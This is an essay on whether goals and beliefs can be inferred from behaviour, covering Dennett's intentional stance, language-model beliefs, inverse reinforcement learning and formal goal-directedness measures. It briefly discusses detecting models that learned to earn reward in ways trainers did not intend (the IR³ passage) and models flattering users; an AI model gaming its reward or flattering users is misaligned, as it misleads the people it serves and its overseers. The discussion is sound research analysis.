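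This doesn't answer Searle about the chess computer. We can predict as wide a variety of its behavior as we can of some animals' behavior, but he would still say it has only as-if goals. Searle tied real intentionality to consciousness, which plays no part in Dennett's criterion. Dennett thought that trying to separate the systems that really have beliefs from those we merely treat as having them would either go on forever or end with someone simply decreeing the answer.

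Searle's case, like Taylor's, is strongest when it concerns our knowledge of ourselves. Anna doesn't find out that she is thirsty by predicting that she will go to the kitchen. Dennett can reply that the thirst she knows about is still a pattern in what she is disposed to do. Many people will feel that this account leaves something out of thirst. It is less clear that the account leaves anything out of a plan to buy a house, which she can have for months while hardly ever thinking about it.

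### When two interpretations do equally well

In "Real Patterns", Brown and Jones appear again, this time predicting the behavior of a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires mostly agree, and both predict her behavior well over the years. Then Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett says that even if Brown is right, his account need not be the truer one. Brown has made mistakes too, such as predicting wrongly whether she would order the steak or the lobster. If neither man can improve his account by learning from the other's successes, there may be no deeper fact about which account describes what she really wanted.

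Dennett disagreed here with his fellow philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison fails for Ella because the choice of interpretation can affect whether someone wins a bet, unlike the choice of temperature scale. Jerry Fodor, by contrast, held that beliefs are structures in the brain, so in principle looking inside Ella's head could show who was right. Dennett concedes that details from her last moments would favour Brown, but says that finding them requires leaving the intentional stance for the design or physical stance.

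He also holds that some interpretations are wrong, such as one that insists Ella didn't want to die on the grounds that she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. In 1981 he had thought that radically different interpretations were a negligible worry in practice for anything as complex as a human being.

Still, Ella's case is a problem for anyone who hopes the stance will reveal a system's goals, because two accounts can agree about thousands of ordinary days but differ about the one that matters most. Dennett can say that both patterns are real, but someone who has to decide whether to leave Ella alone needs to know which to act on. Later researchers have proved how far behaviour leaves goals undetermined for certain formally defined agents, and others have built measures of goal-directedness on Dennett's idea.

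### What does a language model want?

Philosophers often call views like Dennett's interpretationism. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes David Chalmers's remark that if such a view is correct, language models plausibly have beliefs and desires. Chalmers has also suggested reading such attitudes from a model's internals, however. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that interpretationism requires only the right patterns in a system's overall behaviour, not matching internal parts, intelligence, or consciousness.

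Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman developed the view for chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Under their definition, as quoted in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". This is close to Dennett's view, except that he requires the best interpretation rather than a good enough one. If Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella both predict her actions sufficiently well, she would seem to have both sets of desires, so the definition needs a rule for such cases.

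Goldstein and Lederman also depart from Dennett over what counts as the system. A clam or a stockbroker has an obvious boundary, but a language model can play a pirate in one conversation and a tax adviser in another at the same time. In a comment on the newsletter pauldfr, Goldstein explains that he and Lederman treat each conversation, roughly, as an agent with its own beliefs and desires. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a single set for the whole model.

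Dennett's standard supports them up to a point. Knowing what the pirate wants won't help predict what the tax adviser will do. But if both of them flatter the user, an account of the model as a whole will predict the flattery more briefly than a separate account of every conversation. As with Ashby's pendulum, the observer proposes a boundary and tests whether it makes the behaviour predictable, and more than one boundary may work. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider three candidates for the mind, if there is one: the model as it runs in a single conversation, a persona within that conversation, and a persona that belongs to the model more generally. They defend these options with evidence from inside the network, which Dennett's definition doesn't require.

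Others disagree about how much a system's internal states matter. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think that attempts to find beliefs and desires inside a network are too fragile unless they are grounded in behaviour. Dennett would probably side with Friedman and Duede, since he held that an internal state counts as a representation only through its role in regulating the system's behaviour.

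Smolin and Wilder turned the interpretationist idea into an experiment. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will give the higher result. For each case they asked for 16 responses, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They inferred a single number z, the model's degree of belief, from some of its responses and used it to predict the others. When the instructions give a threshold τ above which the model should act, their formula is

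log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of τ).

A higher β means that the model acts more consistently on its belief. If α is 0, z is 60 per cent and τ is one third, the odds of acting are 3 to the power β, so a model with β = 1 would act 75 per cent of the time and one with β = 3 about 96 per cent. For highly capable models, the predicted order of responses was right about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

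The formula has to be this restrictive because, as Wilder explains in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, we can make any behaviour look rational by supposing strange enough beliefs and preferences, so predictability alone isn't enough. The result is good evidence that capable models act as if they have beliefs, at least about yes-or-no questions like these. It is much weaker evidence about goals, because the instructions often told the model which errors to avoid or what a bet would pay. The experimenters supplied those preferences, just as a thermostat's owner sets it to 20 degrees.

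*Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a more direct test of wanting. When researchers make language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved, the models' answers express preferences. The experimenters then tested whether models would produce better work when doing so would bring about the outcomes their answers had favored. The work did not improve, but it did change when the prompt urged the models to try hard, gave them a role to play or suggested that the task was harmful.

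By Dennett's standard, the reported preferences probably aren't the models' desires, because they didn't predict what the models did when something was at stake. Dennett warned in 1981 that language makes people state desires more exactly than they hold them. For example, a customer who orders baked beans has no answer if the waiter asks how many. Similarly, a model that has to choose between two outcomes will name one even if it wants neither.

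The models did respond to urging and to roles, so the intentional stance may still work if we attribute simpler goals to them, such as giving the user the kind of answer the prompt calls for. That would fit Frankish's view in *What are large language models doing?* (2024) that even on a generous reading, language models have few mental states and perform only one type of intentional action. Language agents, programs that use a language model to make and carry out plans, may have more mental states. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses one that plans a Valentine's Day party. An observer who knows about the party can predict much of what that agent will do next.

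## Proofs that behaviour alone does not fix a goal

An observer who already knows about the party has an easier job than one who must work out the agent's goal from its behaviour alone. The second observer faces two separate problems. One is triviality, which arises if every possible way of behaving is the best way to pursue some goal. The other is underdetermination, which arises if many different goals fit everything the agent does. A stricter definition of a goal might solve triviality, but underdetermination requires more evidence or more assumptions. Researchers have proved in some detail which assumptions are enough.

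### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy that earns the most reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from a policy or a record of what an agent did. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), engineers have used it to work out what expert drivers avoid, so that self-driving cars can avoid the same things in places where nobody has demonstrated the driving.

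Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set is large, and it always includes the function that gives every outcome a reward of 0. If tea and coffee are both worth 0, an agent does equally well whether it takes the tea or takes neither, so it may behave exactly like an agent that prefers tea. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no experiment can rule out this solution, although The Gradient's *Learning from humans* dismisses it as silly.

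Even if we exclude the zero reward function, every policy is still optimal for some reward function. We can write one that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, which maximizes a utility function that values exactly those twitches.

A better solution is to restrict what a goal can be about. Suppose that a robot's reward may depend only on which room it ends up in, and that the robot can move freely between three rooms but always stays where it starts. The kitchen must be worth at least as much to it as the hall, because it stays in the kitchen when it starts there, and the hall must be worth at least as much as the kitchen for the same reason. This applies to every pair of rooms, so all three must be worth the same, and the robot does not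 prefer any of them. Since behaviour can rule out a preference under this restriction, saying that another robot does prefer one room is informative.

The drawback of the restriction is that somebody has to choose it. A dancer cares about how she moves, not just where on the stage she finishes, so a definition that counts only final positions would give her no goal.

AI Impacts grants that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but argues that agents still face pressure to pursue goals, because an agent that cares about several things does best to value them consistently. This may be right about how agents develop, but it doesn't help an observer decide whether a twitching creature has a goal now.

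### Changing the reward without changing the behaviour

Even if we know an agent has a goal, we can change its reward function a good deal without changing what it does. The simplest changes are changes of units. If four outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to an agent, we can subtract 1 from each and divide by 3 to get 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard these as two ways of writing the same incentives, like prices in dollars and cents.

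Another change looks much more like a change of goal. Choose any number Φ for each place or situation the agent can be in. Then, in the notation of Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set

new reward for going from s to s′ = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. This is potential shaping.

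Suppose a robot has to carry the post from the hall to the office, where each move earns −1 and delivery earns 10. Going through the corridor takes two moves and earns 8 in total. Taking the lift and crossing the roof takes three moves and earns 7, so the robot uses the corridor. If γ is 1 and Φ is 20 for the roof and 0 everywhere else, the move from the lift to the roof earns 19 instead of −1, and the move from the roof to the office earns −11 instead of 9. The roof route still earns 7 in total. The robot also gains nothing by staying on the roof, because each extra step there still earns −1 and its run ends only at the office. Someone who read the new reward function as a list of what the robot likes would conclude that it likes the roof very much, even though it still takes the corridor.

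*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for agents that make errors in a certain regular way in one fixed environment, the only ways to change the rewards without changing the behaviour are potential shaping and altering rewards in cases that never arise. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that more data from the same environment won't narrow down the possible rewards any further.

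### Letting the observer choose the environment

Amin and Singh asked what an observer could learn by watching the same agent in several environments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. An observer can tell these possibilities apart by moving the walls. In one new maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven steps away, which shows that it values y and gives some idea of how much.

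If the observer can arrange the environment in any way, a simple procedure finds the whole reward function, apart from its units. For example, direct choices between pairs of drinks might show that an agent likes tea best and coffee least. The observer sets the value of tea at 1 and coffee at 0. To find the value of juice, the observer offers the agent either juice for certain or a cup that will contain tea with probability q and coffee otherwise. If the agent gambles when q is 50 per cent but takes the juice when q is 25 per cent, juice is worth between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further choice halves the range, so ten choices locate the value to within about a thousandth. One well-designed experiment can test many drinks at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes.

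Behaviour sometimes fails to fix a goal only because the agent has been watched in too few situations. In simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1, the best method that used a single maze got at least one value wrong by more than 5 on average.

But the procedure assumes that the agent always chooses optimally and wants the same things in every environment. It also excludes agents that want nothing. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) add that the agent must see its whole situation and generalize perfectly to new ones. They doubt that agents built on language models meet these conditions.

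### The agent that always takes tea

People don't always choose optimally. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) discusses an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. We need some such division to describe the patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose reward comes from drinking and whose planner includes an arm that overshoots. Beer's maxim leaves out the planner, so it implies that the patient's purpose is to spill the water.

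Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy regardless. So a complete record of what an agent would do in every situation can't rule out any reward function unless we assume something about the planner.

Suppose that an agent always takes tea from a tray with tea on the left and coffee on the right. At least three accounts fit:

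- Tea is worth 1 to it and coffee 0, and it takes whatever is worth most.
- Tea is worth −1 to it and coffee 0, and it takes whatever is worth least.
- Both are worth 0 to it, and it takes the left-hand cup out of habit.

Swapping the cups can expose the habit, because an agent that reaches left will now take the coffee. An agent with the more flexible habit of taking tea wherever it stands would pass this test.

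No experiment can distinguish an agent that likes tea and acts on its liking from one that likes coffee and always acts against its liking. The two accounts give each option values with opposite signs, so the option with the highest value on one has the lowest on the other. If we add juice, worth 0.4 on the first account and −0.4 on the second, both predict that the agent will take juice when the tea runs out. They also predict the same choice in every gamble. Asking the agent doesn't help, because its answer is more behaviour, and an agent that takes tea against its liking might say that it prefers tea.

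### Why the simplest account may not be the true one

The natural reply is that the perverse account is needlessly complicated. Scientists prefer simple theories, so perhaps we should choose the simplest planner and reward function that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, and argue as follows:

1. Any correct account of an agent lets us compute its policy, by applying the planner to the reward function.
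2. A few more lines of program turn the policy into an empty account, on which the agent simply follows that policy and wants nothing.
3. The empty account is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest correct account.
4. A reasonable account of a human being is considerably longer, because it must also specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are.
5. So a preference for simplicity will favour an empty account over the reasonable one.

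The fourth step is a conjecture, and the weakest part of the argument. A full account of human biases would be long, but so would any other program that produced everything a person does, and the reasonable account may still be the shortest. For a chess program that searches for moves leading to checkmate, the empty account is "do whatever this program would do, and want nothing". This contains the whole program plus the clause "want nothing", which we would drop if we strictly preferred the shorter account.

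The argument may also prove too much, because similar reasoning would show that simplicity is useless in physics, and few people accept that. A physicist could replace the laws of motion with a law that lists every event in the history of the universe. If she already has a short set of laws, she can write this list briefly as "whatever those laws would produce".

This objection does not rule out the reversed account of the tea drinker. It differs from the ordinary account only by two minus signs, which add almost nothing to the length of a program. Which version is shorter may even depend on whether the programming language has a shorter command for finding the highest number or the lowest.

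The two accounts may not always conflict. Engineers often describe a controller as minimizing a cost instead of maximizing a reward, and nobody thinks this changes its goal. If a goal is whatever the behaviour steers towards, the goal is tea on both accounts. The accounts conflict when we treat the reward function as what the agent really wants, since a waiter who believed the reversed account would then bring coffee instead of tea. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the reward function this way because they are concerned with AI systems that infer people's preferences in order to serve them.

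Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who judge each other's motives must share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions they didn't get from observation. Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance makes one such assumption, that the agent is rational, and so never considers that the agent might always pick what it likes least. The assumption may be reasonable, but it doesn't follow from behaviour alone.

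### Errors about the agent's choices and beliefs

An assumption about the planner need not be exactly right. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, under which an agent chooses better options more often, but not always. If tea is worth 1 more than coffee, for example, it might take tea 73 per cent of the time. How often it takes coffee helps show how much better tea is, whereas an agent that always took tea would show only that tea is better. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved that for agents much like this, watching the same agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can reveal its reward function up to a constant.

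Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong such assumptions can be before the inference fails. Inference that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error in that assumption. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, it still identifies the best actions as long as the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best one most often, so it would fail for the perverse tea drinker, which most often chooses what it likes least.

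None of the standard assumptions is safe if the observer has the discount factor wrong. Suppose a child takes one biscuit now over two in an hour, because a reward keeps only 40 per cent of its value for her over an hour. The two later biscuits are then worth 0.8 of a biscuit to her now. An observer who thinks rewards keep 90 per cent of their value would infer that two biscuits are worth less than 1.12 times as much to her as one, and wrongly conclude that she hardly wants a second. Skalse and Abate note that small errors of this kind presumably do less damage, but their proofs don't cover this.

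An agent's beliefs can similarly mislead an observer about its goal. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that a learned reward function can reflect beliefs and constraints that the observer left out. A commuter who drives past a reopened railway station every morning may dislike trains, or she may not know that the station has reopened.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that an agent's beliefs can make its behaviour hard to predict even when we know its goal. They imagine a medical AI whose goal is to cure its patients and which has learned exactly how often each of two treatments works. Among the 40 per cent of patients with a certain blood pressure, treatment B works for everyone and treatment A for half. The AI then moves to a clinic where another drug gives every patient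 that blood pressure.

The AI has never seen what happens to the other 60 per cent when a drug changes their blood pressure, so B may not be the better choice, even though it looks like the obvious one. If the AI believes that all of them would respond to B and none to A, it will expect B to work for 100 per cent of patients and A for 20 per cent. If it believes the opposite, it will expect B to work for 40 per cent and A for 80 per cent. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has seen and done, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

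Watching the AI in more environments narrows the range of beliefs it could have. But if the AI knows only that something about its patients has changed, and not what, its past behaviour does not rule out any decision. The range also widens if the AI has learned a substitute for the intended goal. If we know only that the AI's own standard counts at least 90 per cent of the truly healthy patients as healthy, the AI might rate B up to 64 percentage points below A, instead of 40.

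*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent does well enough at a wide range of tasks, its policy must encode a model of its environment, which an observer could in principle extract. The proof covers only environments that the agent can observe fully, and it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

### Recent results that aim for less

Several recent papers look for a reward function that predicts well enough, rather than the exact one. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies players who respond to each other's strategies, and seeks a reward function that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that if an observer has watched an agent in environments that differ enough, a reward function learned there will carry over to new environments, even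 if other reward functions also fit. If Brown and Jones only wanted to predict what Ella would order for dinner, such a guarantee would be enough, though it wouldn't tell them what she really wanted.

For language models, *IR³* (2026) reaches a more definite answer by assuming more. It tries to detect models that have learned to earn reward in ways their trainers didn't intend. It assumes that training multiplied the probability of each reply by a factor that depends exponentially on the reply's reward. If training doubled the probability of one reply to a prompt and halved that of another, the first reply's reward must be higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. Under this assumption, the changes in probability determine the reward function except for a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt.

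However, the assumption makes finding a reward that fits trivial again. Any change in the probabilities fits the formula, even one caused by a fault in the training software, because we can always define the reward as the logarithm of the change. The resulting function usefully summarises what training did to the model's replies, but calling it the model's goal requires a further argument.

### Must there be no fact, if behaviour doesn't settle it?

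These proofs support Maturana and von Foerster up to a point, since no observer can infer a goal from behaviour without making assumptions. But some of those assumptions are true or false. The observer who misjudged how much the child discounts the future was wrong about her, and he would find that out if he offered her a second biscuit straight away.

Underdetermination is also common in sciences where hardly anyone doubts that there is a fact of the matter. A high temperature may fit both flu and malaria, and measuring it every hour may not distinguish them. Doctors then test the blood, which is a different kind of evidence, rather than conclude that the illness exists only in their descriptions. The theorem about planners is likewise limited to one kind of evidence, behaviour, and doesn't cover what we might learn from the agent's internal workings or from how it was trained.

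The comparison with malaria may not hold for some agents. A malaria parasite is present whether or not we have found it, but an agent may contain nothing that corresponds to a reward function separate from a planner. There might then be no fact about which function it is maximizing. Establishing that would require evidence about how the agent works, which a proof about behaviour cannot provide.

Even then, the agent could have a goal. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is three degrees too cold, an engineer could score the room −3, or −9 by squaring the error, and nothing in the thermostat determines which score is right. But both methods give 20 degrees the highest score, and an engineer whose function was highest at 18 would be wrong about the thermostat.

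## Formal measures of how goal-directed a system is

The proofs about behaviour mostly assume that an agent has a goal and concern which goal it has. Three other definitions give formulas for how strongly a system's behaviour suggests that it has any goal at all. All three develop Dennett's intentional stance, and researchers at the AI company DeepMind helped write each one.

### Agent or device?

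Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A device follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, while an agent picks whatever action best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. The observer works out how probable the system's behaviour would be on each description and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

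Here G is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over a list of possible goals. D is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over a list of possible rules. The formula assumes the observer considered the two descriptions equally likely at the start.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The possible devices reacted only to their own last move and whatever was directly in front of them. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device, which makes the probability of an agent 99.9 per cent. When it ran in circles, its path was more than 200 million times as probable for a device as for an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon,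 when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach.

Another triangle turned whenever it met a wall. A simple reaction predicted its path far better than any of the four goals did. But those goals didn't include avoiding walls, which an onlooker might have suggested, so the calculation didn't compare that goal with the reaction.

Following Dennett, Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. They contrast it with the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. The network's rule is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So a system can be purely reactive and still be easier to describe as an agent.

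### Would it act differently in a different world?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does just what an agent that wanted to stop the water would do. The example is a little unfair, since "it stays where it is" is a short device description that predicts the rock's behavior equally well. The objection is stronger for a wind-up toy whose complicated path happens to end at some cheese.

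For Kenton and colleagues, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Write m for the way the world responds to a system's actions, and π(m) for the policy the system would adopt if it could learn m. Roughly, the system is an agent if

π(m) ≠ π(m′) for some m and m′,

and if this difference disappears once its actions no longer affect anything. The extra condition excludes systems that change for some other reason, such as a machine that runs more slowly in the cold.

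In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares and heads for one of them. It reaches that square 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. If an experimenter then starts putting the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and gives the mouse time to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will change direction, but one that turns right out of habit won't.

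The experimenter can also tell the mouse's ends from its means. If the mouse cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese, it will stop adjusting to changes in the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

By this definition a thermostat is not an agent. If somebody rewires the boiler so it cools the house, the thermostat will still switch it on when the house is cold. Perry made much the same complaint in 1918. Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. They say the same about most reinforcement learning policies, because the finished policy stays fixed but the training process would have produced a different one in a different environment.

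Under the 1943 definition, by contrast, the thermostat is purposeful, because it corrects the temperature as long as the boiler heats. The two definitions differ over what a system has to cope with. A thermostat can cope with an open window but not with a boiler that cools the room, and nothing in the device determines which of these abilities it needs to count as purposeful.

### How much better than chance?

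MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree rather than a yes or no. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

score = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln P_β(choice) − ln(1/n)],

where n is the number of options and P_β(choice) is the probability that a model of a goal-seeker gives to the choice the system actually made. If there are several choices, we add up the terms. The number β says how reliably the model pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best option. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that reaches that level, so that the model assumes nothing about the system except how well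 it does.

Suppose a mouse chooses between two doors, with cheese behind the right one. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, then

P_β(right) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

The model that best predicts a mouse that goes right with probability p also goes right with probability p. The score is therefore

ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

A mouse that goes right half the time scores 0. One that goes right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.693 − 0.325, or about 0.37, and one that always goes right scores about 0.69. Scores are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. MacDermott and colleagues calculate a score of 0.19 for a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and this formula gives the same result.

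The scores measure the evidence for the best cheese-seeking model over coin-tossing. At 0.37 nats per choice, ten choices typically multiply the odds in favor of that model by about 40. At 0.69 nats per choice, ten choices multiply them by 1,024.

A mouse that always goes left also scores 0.69 for the cheese, because the model can predict it perfectly with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since avoiding the cheese every time is no more likely to be an accident than finding it every time. They mention that such a mouse could get a negative score instead. That would separate seeking from avoiding, but it wouldn't help with the agent that takes tea while secretly preferring coffee, because the sign would depend only on which drink the agent ends up with, which is already clear from its behaviour.

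The calculation also depends on where the cheese has been. A mouse with a fixed habit of turning right scores 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right. If the cheese is instead equally likely to be behind either door and the mouse can smell which, the same mouse with the same habit scores 0, because assuming that it wants cheese no longer helps to predict what it does. Kenton and colleagues worried about this kind of accidental match between habit and goal, and the 2024 measure exposes it only if the record includes situations where the habit and the goal would lead to different actions.

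### What the observer supplies

In Orseau's formula, the observer supplies the prior and the lists of agents and devices. A prior of 1 per cent instead of 50 would lower the probability that the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon is an agent from 99.9 per cent to 90. The list of agents can matter much more. For a triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the formula strongly favoured the device description when the list contained only agents with a fixed goal. When Orseau and colleagues added agents that sometimes switch goals, it favoured the agent description just as strongly.

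More evidence usually makes a prior matter less, but it can't correct a poor list of hypotheses. Including every possible program as a device, with more weight on shorter ones, creates another problem. Some of those programs contain a planner and can imitate any agent with a fixed amount of extra code, so the case for calling anything an agent could never grow beyond a certain point. Penalising slow programs weakens this effect, but Orseau and colleagues then worry that everything will look like an agent, because their agents' planning isn't penalised. To compensate, they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals, which may be sensible but doesn't come from observing the triangle.

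Kenton and colleagues' 2022 procedure for identifying decisions and goals requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. They prove that the procedure is correct under certain assumptions, one of which is that agents always choose optimally. But if the observer leaves out the cheese and records only the mouse's position, the procedure will identify the mouse's goal as a position. The observer must also specify which variables describe events and which describe the rules connecting them. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can graph the same mouse with or without variables for the rules, and that the procedure finds an agent only when the graph includes them.

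Their own measure avoids that difficulty but still requires someone to choose the decisions, the outcomes and the possible goals. If the goal can concern the system's own actions, any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score, like the creature that only twitches. They therefore think that scoring a language model on how well it pursues the goal of producing the text it writes would teach us little. Conversely, leaving out the outcome that the system is really steering towards makes the score misleadingly low.

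MacDermott and colleagues also tested their measure in a simulation where an agent crosses a windy grid beside a cliff. An agent that acted at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4 when measured against the simulation's reward function, but 26.1 when a neural network was used to find the best-fitting function of the agent's positions. Both scores describe the same agent, so how goal-directed it is can be measured only after someone specifies which goals to consider.

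*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, tests whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs about things it can't see and acting optimally on those beliefs. The test uses no rival description, but the observer supplies the decision problem that the system is interpreted as solving.

### Missing cheese, black holes and a second mouse

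Rajcic and Søgaard argue that behavioural measures go wrong in simple cases. In one, a mouse wanders a grid that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a random walk is as good as the best strategy, and the mouse might seem to be pursuing cheese perfectly.

MacDermott and colleagues can answer this because they prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. If there is no cheese behind either door, both doors are worth the same, and the model predicts an even split whatever β is. A mouse that always goes right then scores ln ½ − ln ½ = 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available here, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. That is true, but only because none of them is directed at the cheese at all.

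The case does reveal a limitation similar to Scheffler's problem of the missing goal object. A hungry mouse searching every corner of an empty grid also scores 0, and so would a person looking for keys that aren't in the house. Because the score depends on what the searcher can bring about rather than what it is trying to bring about, we would have to put cheese in the grid to find out what the mouse wants.

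In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the proof may not cover this case, because the mouse does choose a direction, and whether that counts depends on what we mean by affecting an outcome. But the proof requires only that every policy does equally well, which is true here, so the score is again 0. If the observer also records how long the mouse survives, and one direction delays its death, the mouse can score above 0 for surviving longer. Rajcic and Søgaard regard such cases as technical problems that are easy to fix.

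They take more seriously the question of how finely to specify a goal. The mouse's goal could be to get this piece of cheese or any cheese, perhaps including cream cheese, and to eat it now or only to have it for later. If the only cheese in the grid is a piece of cheddar within easy reach, all these goals get the same score.

The measure can sometimes distinguish a broad goal from a narrow one. In the cliff experiment, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to four and computed the best policy each time. The policy's score for the reward function it was optimising fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies can reach a larger target. But the policy still headed for the nearest target squares, so the goal that best fitted its behaviour was narrower and scored higher, at 35.4, even though the policy was optimal for the broad goal. This result is good enough for predicting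 where the agent will go, but it gives the wrong answer about what its designers asked for.

In the last of these cases, two mice can smell the cheese and watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard draw each mouse's decision as depending on the other's, which puts a loop in the causal graph, and the mathematics no longer works. Researchers can use game theory instead, but then they must assume that the mice are cooperating or competing, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

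We can avoid the loop by drawing a separate decision for each step, with all the arrows running forward in time, because mice that move at the same moment can't react to each other until the next move. We can also score one mouse while treating the other's policy as part of its environment. The score is still hard to compute, and it may still change whenever the other mouse learns a new behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that a failure to measure something doesn't show that it is absent.

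### Proposals from 2026

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that draws on American case law about intent. It rates AI systems on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and regulators or companies could use the ratings as thresholds. For purpose, a system at level 0 has no representation of a goal and merely reacts. At level 1 it can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, and at level 2 it keeps to its goal within a single context. Level 0 combines having no representation of a goal with merely reacting. AlphaGo's policy network shows that we should separate these, because it merely reacts but plays as if it wants to win. A test of behaviour alone also couldn't establish that a system represents no goal.

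*From Prediction to Self* (2026) introduces "agency gain", which is roughly how much information a system's action carries about what it will sense next, beyond the information already in its past. This measures influence rather than goal-directedness. A toddler banging on a piano strongly influences what she hears next, but she may not be trying to play a tune. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a system must have influence over an outcome to score above 0, but that influence doesn't guarantee a high score.

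*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) instead defines goals by how a language model's internal states precede and guide its actions. No definition is generally accepted, and in September 2026 *Math for AI safety* still presented defining goal and belief precisely as a problem for mathematicians to solve.

### Does dependence on a frame make a measure subjective?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score describes only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. They don't object to using such scores if people state their assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that this dependence on a framework answers the charge that goals are mere interpretation, because the measure makes the interpretation explicit.

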